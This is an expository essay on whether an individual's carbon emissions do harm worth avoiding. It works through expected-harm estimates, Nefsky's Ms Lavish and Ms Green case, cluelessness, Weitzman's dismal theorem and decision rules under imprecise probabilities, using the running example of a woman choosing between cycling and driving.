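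Cycling costs the woman the equivalent of $100 and saves 4 hours of other people's lives on the low estimate, so it is worth it on those grounds alone if she values an hour of a stranger's life at $25 or more. That is about $219,000 for a year of life, which she could reasonably refuse to pay. If the world does very little about climate change, the price drops to about $2 an hour, or $18,000 a year, and refusing is much harder to defend. Deaths are only part of the harm, so the true price is lower in both cases. But on the most cautious of these estimates, her choice is closer than it looks when $185 is compared with $100.

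Hiller also compares the climate risk of driving with the risk of a fatal accident, which drivers already accept. In the United States, road accidents kill 1.11 people for every 100 million miles driven. If each victim loses 40 years, that is about 44 years of life. The emissions from the same 100 million miles take away about 17 years of life on Broome's low estimate and 220 on his high one. Someone who ignores the chance of killing a pedestrian can't claim that the climate risk is clearly smaller, though perhaps she should take both more seriously.

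### Breathing and other harmless acts

The view that every emission carries expected harm may forbid far too much. Bakshi argues that it makes breathing wrong. People breathe out about a kilogram of CO2 a day. Suppose someone could skip one breath every two days without noticing. Taking that breath carries a tiny expected harm, so Broome seems committed to calling it wrong.

The usual answer about breathing is that it adds no carbon to the air overall, because the carbon in a person's breath came out of the air when her food was growing. Contrary to what Bakshi says, Broome can use this answer even though only expected harm matters on his view. If breathing adds no carbon overall, it adds no expected warming either. Even if the full kilogram of carbon dioxide a person breathes out each day counted, it would do about 18 cents of harm at $185 a tonne. Spread over some 20,000 breaths, that is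 about a thousandth of a cent each, which is too little to justify the effort of remembering to skip one.

Bakshi also claims that, on this view, staying at home is wrong, because anything a person does disturbs the weather and can cause a disaster. But the expected harm of driving comes from the warming it adds, not from disturbing the weather, and someone who stays at home adds less warming.

Lawford-Smith, who shares Broome's side of the argument, also worries that the argument condemns too much. One suggestion is that people have some choice about which emissions to give up. Lawford-Smith prefers another, that only some emissions can be wrong, such as those from luxuries rather than from what people need to live. That may be sensible as morality, but it is less helpful as advice to someone who wants less climate harm, because a tonne from heating a cold flat warms the planet as much as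 a tonne from a holiday. The two tonnes differ in what she would lose by cutting them, which the formula already counts.

### Ms Lavish and Ms Green

Nefsky raises a more serious difficulty in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, using the example of Ms Lavish and Ms Green. Ms Lavish has a large house with an indoor pool, often flies away for the weekend, and drives her SUV to a shop just down the street. Most Sundays she drives along a scenic highway for fun. Ms Green lives in a tiny flat without air conditioning and walks, cycles or takes public transport. She keeps an old Toyota, which she occasionally drives to some woods an hour away to hike. Her last holiday abroad was two years ago.

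Nefsky thinks any good account should imply that there is something wrong with Lavish's way of life but not with Green's. Suppose one of Lavish's Sunday drives and one of Green's trips to the woods emit the same amount, give the same pleasure and have equally good alternatives. Expected utility theory then implies the same verdict on both. If the chance of doing harm is too small to outweigh the pleasure, both women may drive, and Lavish may drive every Sunday. If the expected harm is large enough to make Lavish's drive wrong, Green's is wrong too, although she hardly ever drives.

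Suppose each woman's trip, like the 50-mile drive, emits 20 kilograms of carbon dioxide and does $3.70 of expected harm. By this calculation, both trips are justified if each is worth $5 to the driver, and neither is if each is worth $3. The number of other trips either woman has made doesn't affect the result.

One reply is that Lavish is worse than Green because she does this sort of thing all the time. Nefsky accepts that but still finds it implausible that Green does anything wrong. She considers whether Green might be too good a person to criticise, like a patient mother who snaps at her children once. But the mother did do something wrong, and Nefsky thinks Green did not. Another reply is that morality should be demanding in a climate crisis. Nefsky agrees that morality could forbid the trip if it were likely to do serious harm, but thinks this is too much to ask when the chance is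 tiny.

Another reply is that Green enjoys her rare outings more. She may, but Nefsky can change the case so that Lavish loves her Sunday ritual more each week, while Green has good walks near home and only wants a change of scenery. It would also be odd if Green needed an unusually good time in the woods to be allowed to go.

Judging whole lives instead of single trips changes nothing under the standard theory, because the harm of a year's driving is the sum of the harms of the drives. If Lavish gets $5 of pleasure from each Sunday drive and does $3.70 of harm, then over 52 Sundays she gets $260 of pleasure and does about $192 of harm, so the year is justified, just as each drive was. Nefsky mentions a version that assesses only patterns of behaviour and never single acts, but that is a large departure from the theory. It also has trouble with Hiller's motorist, who crosses a continent through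 a series of acts that are each beyond criticism.

Whole lives do matter for planning. Hiller and Lawford-Smith both think that people should settle on habits and plans, such as where to live and whether to own a car, rather than do sums before every trip. Thinking takes time, and the big decisions fix most of the emissions. Green can sensibly make it a rule to drive to the woods a few times a year and not reconsider each trip. This explains why she needn't agonise over a hike, but it doesn't show that her drive is better than an identical one of Lavish's.

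The two Sunday drives carry the same expected harm, but the women differ in what else they could do. Lavish could easily stop driving to the shop down the street, and she could turn down the heating in the pool. Green has already made nearly all the easy cuts. For the next $50 of inconvenience, Lavish could therefore prevent far more harm than Green, which is a good reason to complain about Lavish first. But comparing the drives with other options can also excuse both women. Broome thinks that money does more good in malaria charities than in cutting emissions, so Lavish might be justified in keeping her SUV if she gave generously to those charities.

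None of these replies gives the theory the result Nefsky wants. She thinks the problem is that the theory makes every emission "pro tanto wrong", meaning wrong unless there is a strong enough reason for it. She thinks the same problem affects views on which driving is wrong because the driver takes part in a harmful system. She instead proposes an "imperfect" obligation to keep one's emissions low enough over time, which would allow Green to take her drives and require Lavish to change.

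The dilemma is much less damaging if the question is what someone who wants less climate harm should do. Nefsky herself says it won't persuade people who already accept expected utility theory. She is asking when a person acts wrongly, and wrongness isn't measured in dollars. Green's $3 drive leaves the world 70 cents worse off than if she had stayed at home. It sounds absurd to call that a violation, but not to call it a small loss. Lavish's 52 such drives add up to a loss of about $36 a year, so expected utility theory does treat the two women differently, according to how much harm they do.

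The argument that every tonne carries expected harm doesn't establish the $3.70 figure, which assumes harm of $185 a tonne. At Bilal and Känzig's figure, the same 20 kilograms do more than $20 of harm, and even a drive worth $15 to Green is a mistake. If other people undo half the emissions and the harm is $185 a tonne, the drive does $1.85 of harm, and the $3 drives are fine for both women.

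## The case that the calculation cannot be done

Whether Ms Green should take a drive that is worth $3 to her depends on how much harm a tonne of emissions does and how much of her cut in emissions other people would undo. Some philosophers and economists doubt that anyone can supply those figures, or that the figures would settle the choice. They make three complaints that are easy to confuse: nobody has well-founded probabilities for the effects of one person's cut, people disagree about how to value the effects, and there are effects nobody has thought of. A good answer to one complaint may not answer another.

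### No probabilities

Gesang (2020), in *Utilitarianism and Heuristics*, argues against Hiller's shortcut, which gives each drive a share of all climate harm in proportion to its emissions. The shortcut requires an estimate of the total harm, which Gesang thinks is impossible to make. The philosopher Christoph Lumer tried in 2002, and his forecasts failed because he did not foresee the rise of China. An expected utility calculation would also need probabilities, and Gesang sides with the philosopher Gregor Betz, who writes that "we should not simply make up the numbers".

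The economists Geoffrey Heal and Antony Millner similarly argue in *Uncertainty and Decision in Climate Change Economics* (2013) that the standard expected utility framework is of limited value for climate policy, because it needs a single set of probabilities and researchers disagree about them. For example, research groups have published different probability distributions for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2 in the air. Each distribution is precise, but an economist who wants to use them has to pick one or average them, and nobody has evidence for the weights in the average. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has since narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity, from 1.5 to 4.5°C in 2013 to 2.5 to 4°C in 2021, but economic damage and human behaviour remain much harder to predict.

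An earlier paper by Gesang, *Climate Change* (2017), describes several effects one person's emissions might have. They might add steadily to the harm, matter only by pushing the climate across one or more thresholds, or not matter at all. All of these are possible, and Gesang concludes that expected utility analysis alone cannot give an answer.

That conclusion is too strong. Steady harm and harm that comes in lumps have the same expected size if the average harm per tonne is the same. Only the possibility that the emissions do nothing changes the expected harm, reducing it in proportion to the probability of that outcome. If the woman with the car gives that possibility a probability of 0.3, the expected harm of her tonne falls from $185 to $129.50. She may have no good basis for choosing 0.3 over 0.2 or 0.5, but that is a reason to try several values rather than abandon the calculation.

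Gesang also relies on rough estimates. A drive from Mannheim to Cologne might trigger a climate tipping point, but Gesang thinks the low probability nearly offsets the size of the damage, so the expected harm is unlikely to be immense. Gesang's advice to concentrate on actions with comparatively large potential effects needs the same kind of judgement about expected harm. Gesang does not rule out forecasting altogether either. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman is scathing about experts' long-range predictions, but Gesang points out that Kahneman's main source, the political scientist Philip Tetlock, is less pessimistic and thinks self-critical experts can do better.

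Defenders of expected utility have a more technical reply, based on a mathematical proof that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if she had precise probabilities. If the woman would pay at most $37 for a cut that prevents $185 of harm when it works, she behaves as if it had a 0.2 chance of working. Asker and Stefánsson explain that this doesn't help much, because most people's preferences don't meet the conditions, and even a person whose preferences did might have no access to the numbers. Anyone who infers the 0.2 from the woman's choice can't then use it to tell her what to choose. Broome advises staying with the theory anyway and doing one's best with the probabilities.

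### No agreed values

The philosopher Garrett Cullity thinks people can estimate the expected harm and still not know what to do about it. In *Climate harms* (2019), he multiplies the total harm from the world's emissions during his lifetime by his share of those emissions, about one two-billionth. He starts with estimates that climate change killed 150,000 people in 2000 and 300,000 in 2010. He projects 540,000 deaths a year if CO2 levels stop rising when he dies, and assumes they continue for 1,000 years. His share is about a quarter of a death and 290 cases of serious harm, such as a lost livelihood. Over 80 years at 16 or 17 tonnes a year, that is roughly one death for every 5,000 tonnes, close to Bressler's estimate. Cullity regards his own estimate as a lower bound.

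Dumping toxic waste with that much expected harm would be very hard to justify, especially if the dumper could remove the risk for $500 a year, Cullity's estimate of the cost of his own carbon offsets. But Cullity thinks the comparison leaves out how responsible the emitter is for the harm. Background noise makes aggressive people more likely to become violent, so anyone who makes a noise slightly raises the expected number of assaults. Hardly anyone thinks this makes ordinary noise wrong. The attacker is responsible for the assault, and the noise-maker's part in it is remote.

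The emitter's part in climate harm is less remote than that, but Cullity lists several things that reduce it. One person adds a tiny amount to an existing threat, and the people at risk know about the threat and can take precautions. Governments would have to keep failing for 1,000 years for the harm to reach his estimate. Poverty and injustice also strongly affect who suffers. In *Acts, Omissions, Emissions* (2015), Cullity had already found no way to weigh expected harm, cost and remoteness against one another, and in the later paper he calls the case for individual wrongdoing inconclusive. He then argues that people should join others in offsetting, an argument that does not depend on what one person's payment achieves.

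Cullity's complaint is mostly about blame, which matters less to someone who simply wants less climate harm, but some of his points also bear on the size of the harm. He deliberately ignores the chance that later generations will take the CO2 out of the air, because people who create a threat can't excuse themselves by pointing to others who may remove it. But the woman should count that chance. If the deaths stopped after 100 years instead of 1,000, the same calculation would give 0.027 deaths instead of 0.27.

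Other disputes about value do affect her. Cecchinato (2023), in *Consequentialism and Climate Change*, separates uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about how good or bad those facts are. She might know how many animals a warmer world would kill but not how to compare their deaths with human ones. She might also wonder how bad it is if climate change prevents people from being born. Many think that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. Suppose the added person could have a life worth 5 or a life worth 10. The world with the life worth 10 is surely better. But if adding a happy person never changes a world's value, both worlds are as good as the world without that person, and so equally good.

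The philosopher Krister Bykvist suggests treating doubts about value like doubts about fact. If the woman thinks it equally likely that harm to animals counts for nothing and that it doubles the total, she can use the average, $277.50 a tonne. This works only if both views can be put on one scale, and some moral views can't be. Cecchinato thinks it may be difficult to identify the rational choice when the uncertainty about values is very high.

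### Effects nobody has foreseen

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and Adolf Hitler is later born among her descendants. Small acts change who meets whom and so who is born, and the effects multiply down the generations. Anyone who judges acts by all their consequences therefore seems to have no idea whether any act is right.

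*The Cluelessness Objection* explains that the usual reply is to judge acts by their expected value instead of their actual value. The bandit had no reason to think that the woman's descendants would include a tyrant rather than somebody who prevented a war, so the unforeseeable good and bad cancel out when he decides. If the woman cycles, she will hold up different drivers and perhaps change which children they conceive, but she can ignore those effects for the same reason.

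Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), accepts this reply for what she calls simple cluelessness, in which nothing suggests that the unknown effects favour one option over another. She thinks there is also complex cluelessness, in which the chooser has definite reasons on both sides and no idea how to weigh them. A charity that saves children's lives probably changes the size of later populations, and there are serious arguments both that this will do good and that it will do harm. Those arguments don't cancel out just because nobody can settle them. Estimates of climate harm depend heavily on deaths, so they have the same problem.

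Travel and trade also do both good and harm. Mintz-Woo (2016), in *A New Defence of Probability Discounting*, notes that Bangladesh is at severe risk from climate change but also needs global transport to sell its clothing. If the woman gives up a beach holiday in a poor country, she prevents some climate harm but takes income from the people who work there. Her diesel car benefits poor people much less, so she has less reason to be clueless about its effects.

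Nath (2021), in *Individual Responsibility, Large-Scale Harms, and Radical Uncertainty*, argues that for many acts of this kind nobody has a sound basis for thinking they are more likely to help than to backfire. In Nath's main example, an American named Adam gives up meat, and this happens to be just enough for a large producer to notice the fall in demand. The producer looks for customers abroad, finds plenty, and ends up raising more animals than before. This is unlikely, but Nath thinks it is no less likely than the hoped-for result.

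The woman can allow for this by including the chance that her cut backfires. If the chance that it removes a tonne is p and the chance that it adds one is q, she can expect to prevent 185 × (p − q) dollars of harm. If p and q are equal, as Nath suspects in cases like Adam's, the cut isn't worth making even if it costs her only $1. But Adam helps animals only if producers react to his diet in the right way, whereas the woman's engine burns less diesel whatever anyone else does. Her cut would add a tonne only if other people responded by emitting two more.

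She can't do the same for effects that nobody has imagined. When chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons for refrigerators around 1930, they checked whether the gases were poisonous or flammable. They could not have given a probability to damage to the ozone layer, because nobody thought of it until the 1970s. Asker and Stefánsson call this kind of ignorance even worse for the calculation than imprecise numbers. It also affects every decision, so if unknown effects made it impossible to decide rationally about cycling, they would do the same for pulling a child out of a pond. The woman is much better placed if her aim is fewer deaths from heat and flooding over the next century or two than if it is the best possible history of the universe.

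### Harm without a limit

The economist Martin Weitzman gave a different reason why the calculation can fail, which he called the dismal theorem (2009). Suppose there is a 1/2 chance that climate change does $1 trillion of damage, a 1/4 chance of $2 trillion, a 1/8 chance of $4 trillion, and so on forever. Each possibility adds half a trillion dollars to the expected harm, so the total has no limit. Weitzman argued that climate change could be like this, because scientists know so little about extreme warming that its probability may fall more slowly than its harm rises. Anyone doing a cost–benefit analysis would then have to leave out the possibility of catastrophe or let it outweigh everything else.

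Asker and Stefánsson illustrate the consequences with a pensioner who longs to visit her new grandchild. Her hybrid car can make the trip on electricity except for the last couple of miles, which need fuel. If a climate catastrophe would be infinitely bad, and driving those miles makes one very slightly more likely, then the expected harm of driving them is infinite and she must never go. Some mathematicians avoid this by allowing infinitely small probabilities.

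Broome has a simpler answer. He says "We are a finite species living on a finite planet," so the damage is finite, however bad it is. Asker and Stefánsson agree. If climate change ended all life, the loss would be enormous but finite, because no person or animal can enjoy infinite welfare and the planet will not last forever anyway. The total would also be finite if everyone who would have been born were born into a life of misery.

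This removes the infinity, but the sum is still hard to do. In the series above, the expected damage is about $5 trillion if the doubling stops after ten steps and $10 trillion if it stops after twenty, and nobody knows where it stops. Weitzman thought that the result of an analysis with such a limit would depend heavily on where the economist set it. Suppose the worst catastrophe would cost $50,000 trillion, more than four centuries of world output at today's level. If another trillion tonnes of CO2 made it 0.1 percentage points more likely, each tonne would carry an extra $50 of expected harm. If the increase were one percentage point, the extra harm would be $500 per tonne. Nobody can measure the probability finely enough to tell these two cases apart, but whether the woman should cycle could depend on which is true.

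### Deciding with a range of probabilities

Although she can't settle on one probability, she may not need one. Suppose there are only two possibilities. In state A, her cut removes a tonne from the world's emissions and prevents $185 of harm. In state B, someone else emits the tonne instead and she prevents nothing, as would happen under a firm emissions cap. If p is the probability of state A and c is the cost of the cut to her, and she counts other people's losses as fully as her own, the cut is worth making when

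p > c / 185

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. She only has to judge whether p is above or below it, which is often much easier than saying what p is.

Suppose she has read the experts and can rule out any probability for state A below 0.1 or above 0.6. A $15 cut breaks even at 0.08, so she should make it whichever probability in her range is correct. A $120 cut breaks even at 0.65, so she should not make it. A $60 cut breaks even at 0.32, and giving up her car, which costs her $100, breaks even at 0.54. Both figures are inside her range, so the calculation gives no verdict on either. Asker and Stefánsson recommend this kind of reasoning when they suggest that people compare their options using several plausible sets of numbers.

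She can use the same method for harm. If she is sure that p is at least 0.1, the $15 cut is worth making as long as a tonne does at least $150 of harm. The method also shows her what is worth finding out. Learning where p lies within her range would not change her decision on the $15 cut or the $120 one, but evidence that p was above 0.32 would show that the $60 cut is worth making.

### Rules for when the range gives no verdict

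Decision theorists have proposed rules that don't use probabilities at all, and Heal and Millner review several for use in climate policy. For the $60 cut, the total losses to the woman and everyone else are:

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| She makes the cut | $60 | $245 |
| She doesn't | $185 | $185 |

Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in the 1940s, is the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. If she makes the cut, the worst case is that she pays $60 and the harm happens anyway, a loss of $245. If she doesn't, the most she can lose is $185. Maximin therefore rejects the cut, and would do so even if it cost her one cent. Caution can be a reason for a government that sets policy for the whole world to cut emissions, because doing so may well avoid the worst case. One person can't avoid it, so her cut only adds to what she loses if it happens.

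Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, compares each option with what would have been best in hindsight. If she makes the $60 cut and state B is true, she regrets wasting $60. If she doesn't make it and state A is true, she regrets missing a gain of $125. Under this rule she chooses the option with the smaller maximum regret, so she makes the cut. For a cut costing c, she compares c with 185 − c, so she makes any cut that costs less than $92.50. She would get the same answer by setting p at 0.5, whatever the evidence.

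Another odd feature of minimax regret is that adding an option she wouldn't take can change her choice. Suppose she could instead spend $90 on a permit under the emissions cap and destroy it. This removes a tonne in state B, where the cap is firm, but does nothing in state A. If she can afford only one of the two measures, her maximum regret is now $155 for the $60 cut, $215 for the permit and $125 for doing nothing. By this rule she should now do nothing, although she should have made the cut when the permit wasn't available.

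Other rules do use her range. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that people judge each option by the probability in the range that is worst for it. The worst probability for any cut is 0.1, so she makes only cuts that cost less than $18.50. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that any option is permissible if it is best under at least one probability in the range, so she may make the $60 cut or not.

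| Cost of the cut | Break-even probability | Expected utility, p from 0.1 to 0.6 | Minimax regret | Maximin | Gilboa and Schmeidler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 0.08 | Cut | Cut | Don't | Cut |
| $60 | 0.32 | No verdict | Cut | Don't | Don't |
| $100 | 0.54 | No verdict | Don't | Don't | Don't |
| $120 | 0.65 | Don't | Don't | Don't | Don't |

Nearly everyone who writes about imprecise probabilities agrees that the woman should take an option that comes out best on every probability in her range, but they disagree about other cases. Adam Elga argues in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that a rational person can't have a range at all, because someone with a range could turn down a series of offers that together were certain to benefit her. Suppose the woman can afford both the $60 cut and the $90 permit. Her range doesn't settle whether she should buy either one, so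 on Levi's view she may refuse both. But together they cost $150 and prevent $185 of harm whichever state is true, so by refusing both she passes up a certain gain of $35.

Elga's argument gives her a good reason to consider her options together instead of one at a time, but no evidence for any particular probability. If she picks 0.35 because it is the middle of her range, she will make the $60 cut with an expected gain of $4.75, but she would be unwise to feel strongly about that choice.

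### Risks too small to think about

An individual has limited time and attention as well as limited knowledge. Risk analysts introduced the idea of de minimis risk partly to resist an extreme form of the precautionary principle that would have regulators guard against every danger. Hiller explains that the law need not ban every food ingredient that might slightly raise the risk of cancer, since perhaps every ingredient does.

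There is a respectable case for ignoring tiny probabilities. In a puzzle known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. If the reward is large enough, expected utility theory implies that you should hand over the wallet, however unlikely he is to keep his word. But emitting a tonne of CO2 is not much like accepting the mugger's offer. If a million people each take a one-in-a-million chance of setting off a flood, there will probably be a flood, whereas if a million people give the mugger their wallets, probably none of them will get the reward.

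A cut-off also makes the answer depend on how people divide up the risks. Hiller's motorist could keep each trip's risk below it by crossing the continent in short trips. Grouping outcomes differently has the same effect. Suppose the cut-off is one in a million, and a journey has a 0.6-in-a-million chance of causing a storm and the same chance of causing a drought. The driver may ignore each risk separately, but she must count them if she groups them as a 1.2-in-a-million chance of a weather disaster. Gesang thinks that large actions have a significant expected effect and individual ones don't, and Hiller similarly objects that large actions consist of small ones.

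The opposite shortcut is to treat probable harm as certain. The political theorist Simon Caney argues for this when an activity puts many people's basic rights at risk and those who benefit from it could give it up without losing their own. Mintz-Woo replies that driving meets almost the same conditions because of road deaths, yet Caney doesn't want to forbid it. Because the rule applies to whole social practices, it gives no way to distinguish a trip that adds a little risk for a great benefit from one that adds more risk for almost none.

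Hiller thinks people may still ignore some small risks, because nobody can consider everything. Suppose someone can't choose between careers as a lawyer and a philosopher, and then learns that the lawyer's salary is slightly higher than she thought. Usually that doesn't settle her choice. Hiller thinks this is because she is comparing two rough pictures, "life as a lawyer" and "life as a philosopher", which already leave out many things that matter more than the extra money. He draws from this his Principle of Comparable Disregard, on which someone who is already reasonably ignoring one detail may reasonably ignore any other that matters no more.

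Drivers set off without thinking much about the risk of killing someone, but the principle excuses them only if the climate risk is no greater than the accident risk. A car's emissions cause less loss of life than its accidents on Broome's low estimate, but about five times as much on his high one. Hiller is also unsure how to adjust these figures for the response of fuel markets.

The principle does justify ignoring many smaller harms. Boiling water for tea emits some greenhouse gas, but anyone who ignores the risk of scalding herself can ignore that too. Hiller doesn't claim that the principle always holds, since someone who applies it often enough may ignore a large harm one small piece at a time. On a single day, the woman's ten miles of driving emit about 2.7 kilograms of CO2 and do about 50 cents of expected harm. She is probably already ignoring larger things, such as the chance of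 a puncture or heavy traffic. Over a year, the same trips do $185 of harm, which is more than the $100 that cycling would cost her and too much to ignore.

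## Reasons to cut that do not depend on making a difference

Some philosophers think the woman with the car can have a good reason to cycle even if she lives under a firm emissions cap, or decides that nobody can tell her what difference her tonne of emissions makes. Their arguments don't require estimates of displacement or damage. But cycling costs her the equivalent of $100 a year, so she needs to know whether she has such a reason and whether it is strong enough to justify that cost.

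### Helping without making a difference

*Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023) uses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Ten thousand people lie in the desert in great pain from thirst. Ten thousand others at its edge each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart to be taken out and shared equally among the sufferers. If everyone gives, the pain goes away. But each pint gives each sufferer only about one extra drop, which seems too little for anyone to feel, so each donor can ask what the point of giving is.

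In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Nefsky argues that someone who donates a pint of water to be shared among many thirsty people can help even if the pint makes no difference. Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?* explains her condition for this. An act that could be part of what causes an outcome can help as long as the outcome might still fail to happen at least partly because too few people act that way. The donor can meet this condition because the thirsty people might suffer for lack of pints. Nefsky contrasts this with a driver who feeds a parking meter after six o'clock, when parking is free. The police see time on the meter and don't write a ticket, so the coins play a part in what happens, but they don't help because she was never going to get a ticket for lack of coins.

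Nefsky's account of helping is very different from counting expected harm. *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits* (Nye, Youngman and Williams, 2024) gives the example of an American presidential election in which each candidate has an even chance of winning. One voter may have a 1-in-60-million chance of deciding the result, but on Nefsky's account she has a 50% chance of helping her candidate to win. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, says that people who see their vote as progress towards a result, without expecting to decide it, are getting something importantly right. She thinks that driving less is the same kind of progress towards a less harmful climate, whether or not the harm turns out any different.

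Her argument requires the outcome to be open. If the worst possible warming were already bound to happen, the woman could not help prevent it. A firm emissions cap seems to have the same effect, because the total won't be higher if fewer people cycle. So the argument may help if she doesn't trust the numbers, but not if she knows that others will emit everything she saves.

Fanciullo objects that Nefsky's account also gives people reasons in cases where acting seems pointless. Suppose a single machine replaces the other donors and will release either 9,999 pints or none. Your pint is useless either way, but the thirst might still go unrelieved partly for lack of water, so Nefsky's condition seems to hold. She could reply that a machine doesn't act and that only a lack of acts counts toward her condition. Fanciullo then imagines 9,999 machines, each as likely to release its pint as a person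 would be to give one. On that reply, you would have a good reason to give alongside 9,999 people and none alongside 9,999 machines, although your pint does the same thing in both cases. This is a serious problem for anyone whose concern is the people in the desert, since the source of the water makes no difference to them.

Nefsky thinks a reason to help is stronger when more is at stake, when the act plays a larger causal part and when the outcome is more evenly balanced. Asker (2023) replies in *The problem of collective impact* that the last two conditions may be only weakly met in the case of the climate. People's private choices could matter far less than new laws and technology, and the outcome may not be evenly balanced because too few people may cut their emissions in time. The reason to help can then be as weak as the reason based on small expected harm, which it was supposed to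 improve on.

Suppose that relief is worth $50 to each of the 10,000 thirsty people, or $500,000 in total. If each donor's reason to give is as strong as if she alone produced the whole result, she should give her pint even at a cost of $400,000, and the 10,000 donors would together give up $4 billion to provide $500,000 of relief. If they instead share the result equally, each pint counts for $50. That is a sensible value, but it is also the average benefit of a pint, which is the figure the expected-harm argument started with.

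Nye and colleagues think that reasons to help should be proportional to expected benefits. In one of their cases, one poisoned person needs one dart of antidote to survive and another needs two. Other rescuers have already fired one at each, and you have the last dart. Firing it at the second person saves a life, while firing it at the first may only make it one of the causes of a recovery that would have happened anyway. Hindriks, in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, similarly holds that people have a duty to contribute only if the prospect of helping is good enough and they can raise the chance of success to a suitable extent. Both proposals are plausible, but they bring back the question of what difference an individual's cut makes.

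### A limit instead of a price

Nefsky proposes that Ms Lavish and Ms Green have an imperfect obligation to keep their emissions "low enough" over time. This obligation doesn't assign a value to each tonne. Nefsky compares it to buying fair trade coffee. If one purchase almost certainly makes no difference but everyone's purchases together do, someone may buy an ordinary cup occasionally but not every day.

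Such a duty leaves the woman free to choose which cuts to make. Suppose she emits 14.5 tonnes of CO2 a year, the American average, and "low enough" means the world average of about five. She has to cut 9.5 tonnes, but if she can do that for less than $100 a tonne by flying less or insulating her house, she may keep the car. She can decide by comparing what the cuts would cost, without knowing what a tonne does to the climate.

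Nefsky leaves it to particular theories to set the limit, such as those that ask each person to do a fair share of what everyone owes together. The philosopher Christian Baatz, who holds a view of this kind, says that people must cut their emissions "as far as can reasonably be demanded of them". That standard does not settle whether $100 is a reasonable price, although Baatz does think that in today's world a drive for fun in a gas guzzler very likely exceeds a person's fair share.

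A limit also treats similar tonnes very differently. Someone slightly above it might have to make a cut that costs $1,000 a tonne, while someone slightly below it would be allowed to leave a heater on in an empty room. Nefsky can say that doing more than enough is better but not required. That may be the right way to decide who deserves criticism, but a person who wants less climate harm would turn off the heater before making the $1,000 cut.

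### Taking part in a collective wrong

Parfit also imagined a thousand torturers who each turn a dial by one notch. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but all thousand together cause terrible pain. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit suggests that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. *Justifying Subsistence Emissions* (Vance 2021) quotes a later note on pollution in which Parfit finds it helpful to remember that "I am a member of a group who together do great harm".

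Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), bases responsibility on what people intend. Someone takes part in a joint project if she means to do her part in it. Kutz's main example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945. No single crew's bombs made much difference to the firestorm, but Kutz thinks the airmen were accountable for what they set out to do together. His account is harder to apply to driving, because drivers, unlike the airmen, have no joint project of warming the planet.

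The idea seems to fit better when people join an effort to prevent harm, but Nefsky finds a problem there too. If a donor doubts that her pint of water will do any good, telling her that she would be doing her part doesn't resolve her doubt, because she doubts that pouring it in counts as a part. If doing her part only means showing support, she could do that by holding up a banner and keep the water.

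The philosophers Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren drop the requirement of intention. On their view, people take part if they add to the quantity that causes the outcome, such as the water in the cart or the CO2 in the air. Nefsky replies that a single drop would then make someone as much a participant as a whole pint, although nobody's thirst would be relieved if everyone gave a drop. She also imagines a villain who opens a canal's locks to drown a man who can't swim. A passer-by who slips in to rescue him raises the water level very slightly. The view implies, implausibly, that the passer-by takes part in the drowning and has a reason to stay out, even if the chance of saving him outweighs that reason.

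Vance changes Sinnott-Armstrong's example of the car pushed over a cliff so that, as on a Sunday drive, nobody intends any harm. The four people pushing, one more than the car needs, know that the person inside will die, but they only want the exercise. A jogger sees that one more pair of hands makes no difference and joins in, also for the exercise. The jogger intends no harm and causes none that wouldn't have happened anyway, but joining in is clearly wrong. Vance concludes that it is wrong to take part in a group activity if you foresee that the activity will do severe harm and you could stay out without great sacrifice. On this principle, joyrides are wrong, but the heating and cooking that people need to live are not.

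The woman can presumably give up $100 without great hardship, so on this principle she should cycle. But the principle would give the same answer if cycling saved a kilogram of CO2 instead of a tonne, because it depends on what staying out costs her, not on how much she emits. She could spend $100 on one tiny cut after another without learning that cutting a tonne would have been a better use of the money. Vance also doesn't say exactly when a cost becomes too high, and suggests that people who are deeply attached to their SUVs should wean themselves off them.

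Vance has another argument for basing the duty on membership. If emissions did harm, Vance thinks, even those that people need to survive would be wrong, just as it would be wrong to make a medicine that saves your life but gives off a gas that kills your roommate. On John Nolt's estimate of climate harm, the average person in Kiribati, who emits 0.62 tonnes a year, takes 5.6 years of life from others over a lifetime. But those lifetime emissions total only about 45 tonnes, which would take about a week of life at Broome's lower figure of 4 hours a tonne, and about three months even at 47 hours a tonne. It is much easier to accept that someone may do that much harm in order to live a whole life, so an account based on expected harm can also distinguish subsistence emissions from joyrides.

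The line between luxury and need is hard to draw in policy as well. In *What could justify a prohibition on the luxury emissions*, Corvino (2025) considers a ban on emissions from things only the richest can afford, and argues that the idea of letting everyone emit enough doesn't explain why a ban should cover only those emissions. The line matters least when a cut requires no sacrifice. Even a very weak reason is enough to turn off a light in an empty room, since there is no reason to leave it on, but cycling to work in the rain needs a stronger reason.

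### Living by what she asks of others

Suppose the woman goes to climate marches and drives home from them alone in her diesel car. The philosopher Marion Hourdequin argued in 2010 that integrity requires people's commitments to fit together, so someone who works for climate policy has reason to bring her own life into line with it. Unlike Vance's principle, this argument applies only to people who care about the climate, as the woman does.

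The tax she supports may even imply how much she should be willing to spend on cutting emissions. If she campaigns for a carbon tax of $150 a tonne, she wants everyone to face a charge that would make cuts costing less than $150 a tonne worthwhile. Cycling instead of driving costs her $100 a tonne, so by her own standard people should make that cut. The same reasoning would not require someone who campaigns for a $50 tax to give up the car.

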